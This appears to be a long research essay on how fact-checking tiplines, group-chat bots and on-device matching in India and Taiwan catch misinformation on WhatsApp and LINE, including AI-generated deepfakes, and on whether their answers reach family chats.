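For images, the software compares fingerprints, which are short codes that need to be calculated from what the picture looks like. A code calculated from the exact file would be useless, because messaging apps compress pictures and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different code.

One simple method shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey squares and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than the one to its right and a 0 for each one that isn't. Compression alters the squares' brightness a little but seldom changes which of two neighbours is brighter, so a compressed copy gets almost the same string of ones and zeros. The software counts the positions where two strings differ and treats a low count as a match. It can also match videos by taking fingerprints of individual frames. The method can fail on heavily cropped copies and on newly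 generated videos that repeat an old claim with a different presenter.

Text is harder, because two messages can share most of their words and still need different fact-checks. *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two similarly worded warnings about fake pictures, one of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the other of the cricketer Virat Kohli. It also includes two differently worded messages that one fact-check would cover, both claiming that barbers spread COVID-19 by wiping several customers' noses with the same cloth.

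To compare meanings, the software uses a language model to turn each message into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Messages with similar meanings should get lists that point in similar directions. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the model gives the first barber message (3, 4), the second barber message (4, 3), and a rumour about a military curfew in Mumbai (4, −3). To compare two messages, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the results and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths. Each list has a length of 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5.

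First and second barber messages: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

First barber message and curfew rumour: (3 × 4 + 4 × −3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0

A score of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means they have no direction in common. The software treats pairs that score above a chosen cut-off as matches.

Kazemi and colleagues wanted this to work in Indian languages that had few good models. They started with a model that handled English well and trained a second one to copy it. The training pushed the second model to give both an English sentence and its Hindi translation the same numbers that the first model had given the English version. They did the same for Bengali, Malayalam and Tamil.

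They tested the model on 2,343 pairs of messages and fact-checks that people had labelled for similarity. They scored it using F1, which combines the share of proposed matches that are correct with the share of real matches that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.73 across all five languages, with 0.88 for English, 0.82 for Hindi, 0.79 for Malayalam, 0.74 for Bengali and 0.57 for Tamil. The Tamil score is especially imprecise because only about 33 of the 298 Tamil pairs were real matches.

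Of the software's 89 errors, 65 were missed matches and 24 were wrongly joined pairs. When the software misses a match, the user has to wait while staff repeat a check they have already done. A false match can send the user the wrong answer, although 16 of the 24 wrongly joined pairs shared some claims. Kazemi and colleagues therefore gave fact-checkers a cautious version that grouped messages automatically only if they scored above 0.95. It showed weaker candidates to staff, who could accept or reject them.

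They also ran the model on all 37,823 different text messages sent to the 2019 election tipline, with a cut-off of 0.90. It found 1,305 groups of two or more messages, the largest with 213. A journalist looked at three examples from each of the 559 groups that had at least five messages. In 137 groups the examples were in more than one language, and in 132 of those the journalist could identify the same claim across languages. The research behind a Hindi fact-check can therefore help someone who asks in Tamil, if somebody translates the answer.

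Newer language models probably do better than this 2021 model. But the study covered only text, so we can't infer from it how well a tipline would match AI-generated videos. Software can transcribe a video and match the words, which might catch a new AI-generated doctor reading an old script but would be little use for a silent clip of an explosion.

### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) is a specialist service built for synthetic media. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checking and media organisations, set it up with support from Meta, which owns WhatsApp. DT Next's *MCA, Meta partner to launch WhatsApp tipline to detect deepfakes in India* gave the opening date as 25 March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the general election. Tattle, an Indian group that builds open-source tools against harmful content, had two months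 to prepare the software.

The tipline takes audio and video but not still images. It opened in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, and Tattle's *Annual Report* for the year to February 2025 says the team has since added more languages. When people contact the tipline, a bot asks for the file and offers short videos on how to recognise synthetic media.

In *Year of elections* (2024), Pamposh Raina, who heads the unit, explains that its staff then review every file. If they suspect AI, they run the file through several detectors, some free and others supplied by partners. If at least three indicate AI manipulation, the staff pass the file to outside forensics experts. After hearing from the experts, the unit publishes a report on its website and sends it to the person who asked.

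The three-detector rule saves the experts' time, but it lets software influence which files they see. Raina says detectors struggle with AI speech over music or background noise, so a cloned voice over a soundtrack might be flagged by only one or two. She doesn't explain what happens to a file like that, and she gives no turnaround time.

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit uses four overlapping terms, which it defines on its *Who are we?* page. "AI-generated" covers any video or audio in which AI depicts something that never happened or alters reality, whether or not it misleads anyone. A "deepfake" shows a person, living, dead or invented, doing or saying something they didn't. A "cheapfake" is made with simpler editing, such as slowing a clip down, but may include some AI. "Manipulated" media has been altered, with AI or ordinary software, to create a false or potentially misleading story. A real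 video of a politician with a cloned voice laid over it could fit more than one of these terms, and Raina has asked other experts to help standardise them. A plain "no" matters much more than the choice of term to a relative who wants to know whether the politician really said it.

Raina describes the unit's job as verifying, not fact-checking. The unit itself checks whether AI made or altered the file. It relies on its partner newsrooms (12 in August 2024) to check whether the claim is true, and includes their fact-checks in the reports it sends to users. This suits the AI doctor videos, which need both checks.

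During the election, the unit saw more real videos with synthetic audio added than full deepfakes. It also reported misused voices to ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice-cloning software, which then banned a series of users. An established organisation with a contact at the company can probably get that result more easily than a volunteer answering one message.

There are few public figures on the unit's workload. By August 2024 it had reviewed hundreds of different files. Tattle says more than 10,000 people had used the chatbot by February 2025, but that number includes fact-checkers and doesn't show how many files people sent or how many verdicts they received. Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026) describes a dataset of the unit's work that Tattle has prepared for public release, which should allow others to study the unit's results. Tattle found some files difficult to classify because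 detectors contradicted each other.

Figures from the Indian fact-checker BOOM, one of the unit's partners, give a better idea of demand. *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that 219 of the 1,067 fact-checks BOOM published in 2025 were of AI-generated content. That share was 20.5%, up from 8.35%.

### Three journalists and a false story

In November 2025, videos on X appeared to show three well-known Indian journalists reporting that leaders of the governing alliance in the state of Bihar had sent money to the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister. *How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X* (Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury, 2025) linked the videos to a network of accounts, several of which X listed as being in Pakistan.

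BOOM's staff ran the video of one journalist, Ravish Kumar, through a voice detector, which gave it an authenticity score of 1 out of 100. They then found the original report on Kumar's YouTube channel, in which he didn't mention the payments. BOOM concluded that somebody had altered the real footage and added an AI clone of his voice.

BOOM checked the videos of the other two journalists, Palki Sharma and Shiv Aroor, with DeepFake-O-Meter, a service that runs a file through many detectors. Most of the detectors flagged both the pictures and the sound. BOOM also consulted the DAU, which ran the clips through several more audio and video tools. Another clue was that the voice in more than one of the fakes mispronounced the name of Bihar's chief minister, Nitish Kumar, as "Neetish".

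In this case the DAU received the file from a newsroom, not a family chat. A volunteer could also have found the best evidence against the Ravish Kumar video, since anyone can watch his YouTube channel. The same is true of a clip that appeared to show an Israeli soldier begging Iran for mercy. Newschecker, another partner, noticed the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator, in the corner before running any detector. One detector then estimated an 88% chance that the clip was AI-generated, and the DAU found signs of AI in the audio. The forensic work made these verdicts more secure, but the checkers could have reached them without it. The case for specialists is stronger for files like the Bolivian recordings, which have no watermark and no original to find.

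### Taiwan's professional services

MyGoPen is one of the two professional sites that Zhao and Naaman compared with Cofacts. Its founder, an engineer named Charles Yeh, saw his mother-in-law picking the green onions out of her food because she had read in messages that they harm the liver. He wrote a correction and shared it on LINE, and strangers started sending him questions. In 2015 he launched the website, whose name sounds like the Taiwanese for "don't fool me again". It grew from a volunteer effort into a company and joined the International Fact-Checking Network's list of approved organisations, which must disclose their funding and correct their errors openly.

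Two non-profit groups, Taiwan Media Watch and the Association for Quality Journalism, founded the Taiwan FactCheck Center in 2018. Its staff are journalists, and they send difficult files to outside experts, as they did with the "Doctor Chen Chi-ming" videos and the recording of Lai Ching-te. The Center is useful largely because it knows whom to ask and because institutions such as hospitals will return its calls.

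LINE set up a fact-checking account in 2019, but doesn't judge the messages itself. A user forwards a message to LINE Fact Checker, which looks for a match in its partners' work and passes on what they found. The partners at launch included MyGoPen and the Center, but also Cofacts, so a user could get a volunteer's answer through an official LINE account. This is convenient for someone who doesn't want to learn which organisation checks what, but the user gives up some privacy because LINE's end-to-end encryption doesn't cover official accounts.

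### How long people wait

Critics say specialist checking is too slow for group chats. The best figures on delay come from Shahi and Hale's study of six Indian fact-checking organisations that ran WhatsApp tiplines during the 2021 state elections. The study covers 580 text claims in English, Hindi or Telugu, which 451 people sent between March and May. India's second COVID-19 wave was at its height in this period, and more of the claims were about the virus than about the elections.

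The organisations took an average of 2.92 days from the first request to publish a fact-check, and dealt with about 94% of claims within four days. The study's averages by language are 2.15 days for English, 2.98 for Hindi and 3.2 for Telugu. Weighted by the number of claims, these come to about 2.6 days rather than 2.92, so two and a half to three days is a safer estimate of the wait.

That probably understates how long people waited for an answer to a new question, because the sample excludes messages that fact-checkers never processed. The study also measured the time to publication, not the time until the answer reached the user.

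Many people waited and still didn't find out whether the message was true. Fact-checkers rated 105 of the claims false, 33 partly false and 58 true, but gave the other 384 (66%) some other response, such as "out of scope" or "please send more". Some of these messages were only requests for help or complaints about a hospital. Others look checkable, including a warning that 276 newspaper distributors in Jaipur had tested positive for COVID-19, to which fact-checkers replied "please send more".

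The data covers text from before cheap AI video, and it doesn't include users' ages. Video could well take longer to check, since staff may have to run several tools and wait for an outside expert, and it spreads in the meantime. *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* describes a clip that had flooded WhatsApp groups across India by the time it reached the newsroom of Factly, a fact-checking organisation. Factly's founder, Rakesh Dubbudu, says he can tell instinctively when a video is fake, from body language or added sound. But he says existing detectors can't conclusively prove it for clips shorter than ten seconds, which are becoming more common. An experienced checker may therefore suspect a fake within a minute but have no conclusive evidence to publish.

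Defenders of specialist checking can reply that the delay mainly affects the first person to ask. Once a fact-check exists, the tipline can match later queries to it and answer them in seconds. This argument is strong for a chain message that returns every winter, but weaker for a video that peaks on its first day, because most people who forward it to a tipline will have to wait for the fact-check.

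They can also argue that some of the delay is worthwhile. In one of the few cases where Cofacts volunteers and professionals disagreed, it was MyGoPen that had asked the hospital whether it really offered the treatment. A viewer thinking of giving up diabetes medicine is better off waiting a day for the hospital's answer than getting a wrong one in ten minutes. Meanwhile, the tipline could tell the user that nobody has confirmed the video and not to act on it yet.

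### Who pays for it

Paid staff need a steady income, and much of the money for fact-checking has come from the companies whose apps carry the rumours. Since 2016 Meta has paid independent organisations to check posts on Facebook and, later, its other public platforms. It also backed the DAU. Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) presented the tipline as part of the company's effort to help people verify information on WhatsApp.

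Critics worry that a company that funds fact-checkers can shape their work or stop paying for it. Meta has done some of both. It exempted politicians' own posts from its fact-checking programme, and in January 2025 it announced it would replace the programme in the United States with notes written by users. American fact-checkers lost their Meta contracts that spring.

Meta said at the time that nothing was changing in other countries for the moment. That was nearly two years ago, and it is uncertain how much Meta still pays fact-checkers outside the United States in late 2026. An organisation in India or Taiwan that depends on this income could lose it if Meta's leaders in California decide to end it, even if the organisation's tipline is busier than ever.

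Fact-checkers have some protection against interference. The network's rules require them to disclose who funds them, and Taiwan FactCheck Center refuses money from governments, political parties and politicians. The public chooses what to send to a tipline, so Meta doesn't control which messages reach the staff. The DAU has also published its code, which another organisation could use if the unit closed, though that organisation would still have to pay salaries and persuade the forensics experts to help.

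Volunteer services also depend on platforms. Cofacts, for example, relies on notifications donated by LINE. But most of its volunteers could still write replies if a sponsor left, whereas a specialist service that can't pay its staff has nobody to work through the queue.

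## The case for checks inside the chat

Cofacts and the specialist tiplines check a message only after somebody forwards it, and people have little reason to forward a message they believe. One of Wu, Wang and Yan's interviewees trusted everything from close contacts, and would have had little reason to send those messages to a tipline, however good its staff. Developers put checking software in the chat so that the answer will appear whether or not anyone asks.

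Audrey Tang made this argument in a 2019 conversation published on archive.tw, using the example of a family chat with ten members. Tang described a bot from the security company Trend Micro that drew on Cofacts' database. Once one relative adds it to the group, it reads what people post and replies unprompted. The other nine don't have to learn anything about Cofacts, because the bot corrects them when they share something false. Tang said the bot also saves people from confronting their family, since the correction comes from an "antivirus bot" and not from a child or sibling.

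The Christian Science Monitor's *How a media literacy group in Taiwan is teaching senior citizens* describes the same gap. Fact-checking services rely on people being able to find a website or add a bot, but many of those most affected are the least comfortable with technology. The media literacy group responded by teaching older people in person. A bot in a chat group still requires some skill, but only from one member.

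### How Auntie Meiyu works

Carol Hsu, a Taiwanese programmer living abroad, built Auntie Meiyu at the end of 2018. She told Taiwan FactCheck Center that her family's LINE group contained so many false health messages that she couldn't read them all. She wrote the bot in one night and posted about it for her friends, and by morning many people had shared the post. Gogolook, which makes the caller-ID app Whoscall, became her partner in 2020.

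Only group members can invite the bot, and they can also remove it, as Hsu explained in a reply on Cofacts. The bot posts an introduction when it joins. LINE allows only one bot in a group at a time, according to its developer guide *Group chats and multi-person chats*, so a family that already has a translation bot must choose between the two.

Once the bot is in the group, LINE sends the bot's server a copy of each message. In the original version, the server searched the Cofacts database for similar entries, compared their full text with the message and picked the closest. The bot replied only if that entry and the message were roughly 80% alike, according to an explanation on Cofacts. According to the same explanation, Hsu wanted to help people who have trouble typing.

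This removes a safeguard in Cofacts' own bot, which let Mei-chun Lee reject the matches it found for the marijuana rumour. Auntie Meiyu selects a match automatically and posts it to the whole group, so a family that asked nothing might receive the Canadian answer to the Californian rumour.

A bot's silence is ambiguous too. The message may be harmless, or the database may have nothing like it, and a relative could take the silence for approval. Auntie Meiyu's website tells people who get no response to ask the bot in a private chat, where they can also report a new rumour. They are then using it as a tipline, which requires somebody to doubt the message first.

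The bot gets all its fact-checks from others. It began with the volunteers' replies on Cofacts and later also worked with Taiwan FactCheck Center and MyGoPen, according to an industry representative the Center interviewed. The bot's website now names only MyGoPen as a source of fact-checks. Its other sources are Whoscall's phone numbers, a police database of suspicious LINE accounts and a service that shows whether an email address has appeared in a data breach. A family that adds a group bot therefore still depends on volunteers or specialists for answers.

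While she was still running the bot alone, Hsu told the Center that 300,000 people had added it as a friend. She said it sent about 800,000 responses on an ordinary day and 1.2 million at its peak, using a server costing about NT$1,200 (roughly US$40) a month. That many corrections a day seems implausible, and the figure may include every message the server processed. Bui gives a later total of 500,000 subscribers. Neither total shows how many groups have the bot, and Hsu said she couldn't work out how many people it reached.

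Hsu also described a bot that reacts to text. Unless a later version can handle more than text, the bot will not reply to a video of an AI-generated doctor sent without a caption.

### Sparing the family a quarrel

Lee and Fussell (2025) interviewed 27 people who had added the Auntie Meiyu bot to their groups. The bot spared them a quarrel with relatives because it made the corrections for them. This is an advantage if, as *Community‐Driven Fact‐Checking on WhatsApp* found, people often ignore corrections from other members or take offence at being corrected in front of the group. Mei-chun Lee's volunteers had used Cofacts similarly, but they still had to forward its answer under their own names.

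The interviewees also found the bot annoying for its tone and its errors. A relative can let a harmless exaggeration pass or speak to the sender privately later, but a group bot replies publicly to any message that produces a match, and the person who invited it may have to apologise for it. Because the interviewees were the people who wanted the bot, their accounts are weak evidence of how it felt to those it corrected.

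A little evidence comes from older people themselves. At a Taipei workshop for older residents, described by Taiwan FactCheck Center, one learner said that their family's group already had the Trend Micro bot and that it sent an alert every time false information appeared. However, the learner could have noticed only the messages that the bot caught. In Peng, Lee and Lim's *Leveraging Chatbots to Combat Health Misinformation for Older Adults*, older people helped design such a tool. They wanted a chatbot to mediate conflict and help them reach their own conclusions, which is quite different from a bot that announces a verdict. They also distrusted technology companies.

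Distrust also came up in Germany. *Fighting Fakes on WhatsApp* draws on interviews from the winter of 2020–21 with 18 people aged 22 to 78 about the idea of fact-checking bots in messaging apps. The interviewees thought a bot might help educate others, but they weighed safety against privacy and were suspicious of whoever would select the facts.

### What a group gives up

A chain message in Taiwan told people to refuse Auntie Meiyu, claiming that Audrey Tang had built it to monitor their conversations. Taiwan FactCheck Center rated this partly false. Tang didn't build it, and Hsu said she stored no messages and couldn't afford to. But the bot does receive the group's messages, so the warning had some basis. Another message, preserved on Cofacts, compared inviting the bot to bringing in a stranger who sits silently in the dark.

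Adding a bot also switches off Letter Sealing, LINE's end-to-end encryption, for all later messages in the group, according to the company's encryption report (LINE, 2025; last revised in February 2026). LINE still encrypts messages between each phone and its servers, but it can read them on the servers and pass them to the bot's operator. This applies even to messages unrelated to rumours, such as those about hospital appointments and bank transfers.

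A family that adds a bot to its group loses more protection now than it did in 2018. Letter Sealing then covered only text and locations, so LINE's servers could already read photographs and voice messages. LINE finished extending it to images, voice messages, videos and other files in November 2024, so a group that adds a bot gives up that protection too. Groups with more than 50 members lose nothing, because Letter Sealing doesn't cover them.

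LINE's guide shows that each message reaches the bot's server with one code for the group and another for the sender. Neither code is a name or phone number, which fits Hsu's statement that she didn't know who her users were. A less scrupulous operator could still use the codes to collect one person's messages over several months. A security expert told the Center that storing messages was technically possible, and advised people to choose reputable bots and avoid those of unknown origin. Families have to trust the operator's account of what happens on the server. A member who invites the bot also exposes everyone else's messages, including those of relatives who may not understand what has joined the group.

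### WhatsApp's rules in 2026

WhatsApp does not offer fact-checkers an official way to add a bot to a family's existing group. With its programming interface for groups, a business creates a new group and sends out an invitation link, and people decide whether to join. Meta's *Group management* (2026) states that a business cannot add participants itself.

Meta's *Groups API* (2026), updated in June, limits these groups to eight participants and one business each. Only organisations with an Official Business Account, which Meta grants, can create them, and they pay for each message. One business number can run up to 10,000 groups and so serve at most 80,000 people, far fewer than have added Auntie Meiyu on LINE.

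A family that wanted a checking bot would therefore have to move its conversation into a small group that the fact-checker controls. The relatives who never doubt a message seem the least likely to move. Developers can instead use unofficial software to run an ordinary WhatsApp account, which someone can add to any group, but this breaks WhatsApp's terms and the company can ban the account.

In June 2026, European regulators challenged a related restriction by giving Meta five days to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). Meta planned to appeal. The dispute is about competition between assistants and the fees they pay, so the order probably does not open family groups to bots.

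### Checking on the phone

A phone can read the messages that WhatsApp's servers cannot. Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, proposed that the app use this to look for known hoaxes, without sending anyone's messages to an outside server. The phone would match images by fingerprint, much as tiplines do:

1. WhatsApp compiles a list of fingerprints of images that fact-checkers have found to be false. It can take them from public fact-checks or from checks that Facebook has already commissioned.
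2. The app downloads the list to each phone and updates it from time to time.
3. When someone is about to send an image, their phone calculates its fingerprint and looks for it on the list. If it finds a match, the app can show a warning or refuse to send the image.
4. The phone encrypts the image and sends it in the usual way.
5. The recipient's phone unlocks the image, calculates the fingerprint again and checks its own copy of the list.
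6. If there is a match, the app warns the recipient and shows where the fact-check appeared. It can also stop them from forwarding the image.

The list need not take up much space. Each fingerprint in the study is 32 bytes (256 bits), so 100,000 of them would take up 3.2 megabytes, about as much as one photograph. Reis and colleagues suggest shrinking the list further with a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item is in a set. But a standard Bloom filter finds only exact matches, and a compressed copy of a picture may have a slightly different fingerprint, so keeping the full list would probably be worth the space.

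Reis and colleagues tested how much a list could catch, using images from public political WhatsApp groups collected around the time of Brazil's 2018 election and India's 2019 election. They counted how often people shared images that fact-checkers had rated false, before and after the first fact-check.

| | False images found | Total shares | Shares after the fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brazil** | 135 | 2,209 | 40.7% |
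| **India** | 205 | 2,944 | 82.2% |

One picture, which people shared 1,089 times after fact-checkers had checked it, greatly raises the Indian figure. Without it, the figure falls to 71.7%. Even so, much of the sharing in both countries happened after a fact-check was available, and the people sharing the images either hadn't seen it or didn't care.

These percentages are an upper limit on what warnings could prevent, since some people would ignore the warnings. The sample is also biased in the proposal's favour because it includes only images that fact-checkers eventually examined, and a newly made or heavily altered fake would not be on the list. The data covers still images in political groups that anyone could join, from before AI video was cheap, and doesn't include ages, so the results might be quite different for a family chat.

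#### Who controls the list

In the basic design, WhatsApp keeps the list but learns nothing about what people send, because the matching happens on the phone. But Reis and colleagues add that WhatsApp's owner could optionally count the matches and gather statistics on users who repeatedly send listed images. The company would then learn that a particular person had sent something on the list, which end-to-end encryption is supposed to prevent.

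The privacy objection applies even without the option. Images are still encrypted, but the phone checks each one first, and whoever controls the list decides what it looks for. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the picture it came from, so users couldn't tell whether the list covered health hoaxes or photographs of a protest. A government that wanted to suppress those photographs could order WhatsApp to add their fingerprints. Apple faced the same objection after announcing in August 2021 that iPhones would compare photographs with fingerprints of known child-abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. It dropped the plan in December 2022.

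Reis and colleagues present their design as a compromise between governments that want a back door into encrypted messages and a company that says encryption makes moderation impossible. They argue that most users never share viral misinformation and would hardly notice the change. They also point out that WhatsApp already scans profile photographs for illegal content, though people expect those to be seen more widely than a photograph sent to a relative.

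The reply works for a system that only shows warnings, reports nothing to the company and links every fingerprint to a published fact-check that outsiders can inspect. It is much weaker for a system that blocks images or counts repeat senders, both of which the proposal allows. WhatsApp could also move from the first system to the second with a software update. Reis and colleagues concede that the extra software on the phone increases the potential for security breaches.

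Matching on the phone exposes far less of what a family says than Auntie Meiyu does, and it would reach relatives in groups where nobody thought to add a bot. But a family can remove Auntie Meiyu, while a check built into WhatsApp would apply to everyone who uses the app.

### Bots that start a discussion

Some researchers would have the bot ask group members what they think. For *Conversational Agents to Facilitate Deliberation on Harmful Content in WhatsApp Groups*, Agarwal, Shahid and Vashistha (2024) showed 21 people in India a mock-up of such a bot. In the mock-up, a member of a friend group forwards a claim that all vaccinated people will die within two years. The bot announces that the group should discuss the message, then privately asks each member to rate its accuracy from 1 to 10 and explain the rating. Four hours later, it posts the average rating and the reasons, without names,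 and invites everyone to discuss them.

The interviewees liked the anonymity because they could disagree without confronting a friend or relative. They also liked that the bot was neutral, but expected it to be useless in groups where everyone already thinks alike.

The interviewees had more trouble deciding what should trigger the bot. If it scans every message, it has access to private conversations and family photographs, which worried them most in small groups. If a member has to call it, it doesn't scan everything, but people in a close-knit group could guess who called it and start a quarrel. The interviewees therefore thought the second option suited larger groups. Both options cause problems in family chats, which are usually small and close-knit.

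A discussion can also go wrong. Suppose five relatives rate a false cancer cure 9, 9, 8, 8 and 1 out of 10. The bot would report an average of 7, and the view of the one person who knew better would be a single anonymous line in the summary. One interviewee, a village leader, preferred a bot that looked for an authoritative source before asking for opinions, which would make it more like a fact-checker.

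Nobody in the study was older than 42, and nobody used a working bot in a real group. The older people in the study by Peng and colleagues did want help reaching their own conclusions, so the idea may suit them better than a verdict. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of a one-to-one tool with a similar aim also said it supported reflection.

But people can answer a bot's questions without thinking about them. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes a chatbot, tested in three countries, that led people through the steps of checking a picture. In one conversation, about a claim that more than 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania, the bot asked an American participant to describe the picture. The participant replied that it was a good topic. The bot moved on to its next question, got another vague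 reply, and then supplied the answer itself, which was that the picture showed a parade in Ohio in 2020.

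## Do the services see what circulates, and do their answers reach the groups?

A checking service can answer a rumour only after somebody sends it in or a group bot detects it, and the answer helps a group only if it reaches the people who saw the rumour. A service can do well at one of these and badly at the other. For example, one doubtful recipient can send a video to a tipline, but the thousands of other people who received it won't see the reply.

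### How much content reaches a tipline

The best measurement comes from the tipline that PROTO ran for India's 2019 general election. In *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms*, Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022) compared the 157,995 messages it received between March and June 2019 with posts from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about politics. They matched images by fingerprint, and they matched texts by meaning with a language model that Kazemi and others had built for Indian languages.

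Among items shared more than 100 times in the public groups, 67% of images and 23% of texts also reached the tipline. The real figure for texts may be higher, because most of the text-matching model's errors in testing were missed matches.

Popular items are more likely to reach a tipline because only one person has to send them in. Suppose 5,000 people see an image, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of forwarding it to the tipline. The chance that at least one person forwards it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If only 50 people see the image, the chance is about 5%.

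A tipline can therefore receive much of the most popular content from very few users. Even if each of those 157,995 messages had come from a different person, the senders would have been about 0.04% of India's 400 million WhatsApp users.

About half of the images that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups appeared in the groups first, but among the most-shared tenth, around 80% reached the tipline first. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that these images had already been circulating in smaller private chats.

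They also calculated that 38.9% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the public groups came after the item had reached the tipline. Instant answers could have prevented at most these shares, even if everyone had seen and believed them. The image figure is oddly low. If half of the images, and most of the popular ones, reached the tipline first, more than half of the image shares should have come afterwards. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the 38.9% is best treated as a rough estimate.

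Many items that reach a tipline never get an answer. The public groups contained 119 clusters of similar texts that people had shared more than 100 times. Only 12 matched an Indian fact-check from the period, although more than twice that many had reached the tipline. Some of the clusters without a match may have been true or contained nothing to check, but fact-checkers also miss plenty of false material. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that they covered fewer than half of the prominent false narratives in the election campaign it examined.

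The 2019 tipline data consists of texts, images and links, so it doesn't show how many video or audio files a tipline would receive. It also predates cheap AI video.

### Why a family chat may be different

All WhatsApp groups start out private, and a group becomes public when someone posts its invitation link online. Shahid, Agarwal and Vashistha explain in *One Style Does Not Regulate All* (2025) that public groups bring strangers together, while most private ones consist of family, friends or neighbours. The 2019 comparison used public groups because researchers could join them. A survey that Kazemi and colleagues cite found that just over one in six Indian WhatsApp users belonged to a public political group.

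Public political groups carry a lot of election material, while family chats may carry more health tips. People may also be less likely to doubt what a relative sends. If that lowers each person's chance of forwarding the image in the earlier example to the tipline from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the chance that the tipline receives it falls from 99% to 39%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a tipline could miss much of what is popular among relatives even if it catches most of what is equally popular among strangers.

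The tipline also had unusual publicity, with coverage in the national and international press and ads by PROTO on Facebook. Shahid and colleagues report that people ordinarily make little use of tiplines, partly because checking takes time and most users find it exhausting to verify everything they receive.

*Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election* (2024) found that some users of three fact-checkers' tiplines sent in far more than others, so what the tiplines received partly reflects the chats and interests of a few keen people. Of the 6,383 users who sent at least two messages, 93% used only one tipline. In the Indian data from 2021, Shahi and Hale found nobody whose fact-checked claims had gone to more than one organisation. That result is weaker than it sounds, because 451 people sent only 580 claims, so most can't have sent more than one. Still, if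 people rarely try a second service, those who don't get an answer from one tipline are unlikely to get it from another.

About three-quarters of the image clusters that reached the 2019 tipline had no match in the public groups. Some of these probably came from private chats, but the share of private content that reaches the tipline is unknown because nobody knows how much else was in those chats.

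For Taiwan, there is plenty of data on what people send to fact-checking services, but apparently no comparable sample of what circulates. *The Evolution of Rumors on a Closed Platform during COVID-19* (2021) analysed 210,221 messages that people forwarded to one LINE fact-checking bot between January and July 2020, or about 1,000 a day. Without a sample of LINE groups from the same months, we can't tell whether the bot received most of the rumours in circulation or a small fraction.

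What a service sees also depends on which file types it accepts. In *How Accurate Is This Information?*, a November 2024 interview published by LY Corporation, the company behind LINE, staff explain that the LINE Fact Checker account originally accepted only text. It began reading text inside images in April 2023 and transcribing audio in June 2024. The interview doesn't list video among the accepted formats. Someone who receives a video of an AI doctor as a YouTube link could submit the link, but may have nothing the account accepts if the video arrives as a downloaded file.

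### How often a fact-check gets back to a group

To study private groups, researchers need members to share their messages. In *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025) collected 1,391 viral messages this way, meaning messages that WhatsApp had labelled "Forwarded many times", from India, Indonesia and Colombia. Local annotators, including a professional fact-checker in India, judged whether each message was false or misleading and read the ten messages on either side of it.

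| | India | Indonesia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 31 | 74 | 75 |
| **Ages** | 21–34 | 18–24 | 18–64 |
| **Groups** | 164 | 97 | 140 |
| **Viral messages** | 604 | 177 | 610 |
| **Misinformation** | 158 | 53 | 64 |
| **Misinformation that fact-checkers had already debunked** | 60 | 17 | 20 |

The annotators found no fact-checks in the groups, whether as text, image, video or link, and almost no members correcting false messages themselves. Yet fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of the 275 false messages (35%). In Indonesia, people kept forwarding a story about a student who died after eating chocolate straight after instant noodles, although the country's communication agency had rated it false. Nobody in the groups disputed it. In Colombia, a story about escaped convicts abducting children had been circulating in Latin America since 2016.

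Garimella and colleagues consider whether the fact-checks fail to reach these groups or reach people who share the rumours anyway, and they favour the first explanation. The missing fact-checks support it, but the method would have overlooked some that did reach the groups. A fact-check that only a few people had forwarded would not have counted as viral, so annotators would have seen it only if it was within ten messages of a viral message. In a busy group, a reply posted the next morning could easily fall outside that range. The sample would also leave out any rumour that a fact-check had stopped from going viral.

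The 401 groups in the study only partly represent family chats. Based on the study's percentages, roughly 40 were family groups. The collection tool left out any group with fewer than six members, such as a chat between two parents and their three children.

The participants were also young. Only the Colombian sample included anyone over 34, and its oldest member was 64. The Indian participants were all men from one village, and the Indonesian ones were university students recruited through a popular Twitter account. The study doesn't report results by age. An older relative may share some groups with a 20-year-old student, but also belong to groups of former colleagues, neighbours or temple friends that the student never sees.

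Nearly half of the misinformation in each country was video, a format the 2019 tipline comparison did not include. The study doesn't count how many of these videos were synthetic. Its messages date from mid-2023 to August 2024, before the surge in AI-generated doctors on Taiwanese YouTube.

#### Why answers may not arrive

Seelam, Paul Choudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks are for the Top 0.1%*, see the problem in rural India as partly one of distribution. They interviewed 12 prominent fact-checking organisations about how they serve people in villages. The organisations publish in local languages and work with networks of stringers (freelance local reporters), but have severe difficulty expanding this work and getting rural users to engage with it. The study didn't survey villagers, so the 0.1% in its title is not an estimate of how many have heard of fact-checks.

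People who get an answer may also keep it to themselves. Around the time LINE launched its checking service in 2019, Taiwan's public broadcaster, PTS, reported that only 25% of the public had ever passed on corrected information.

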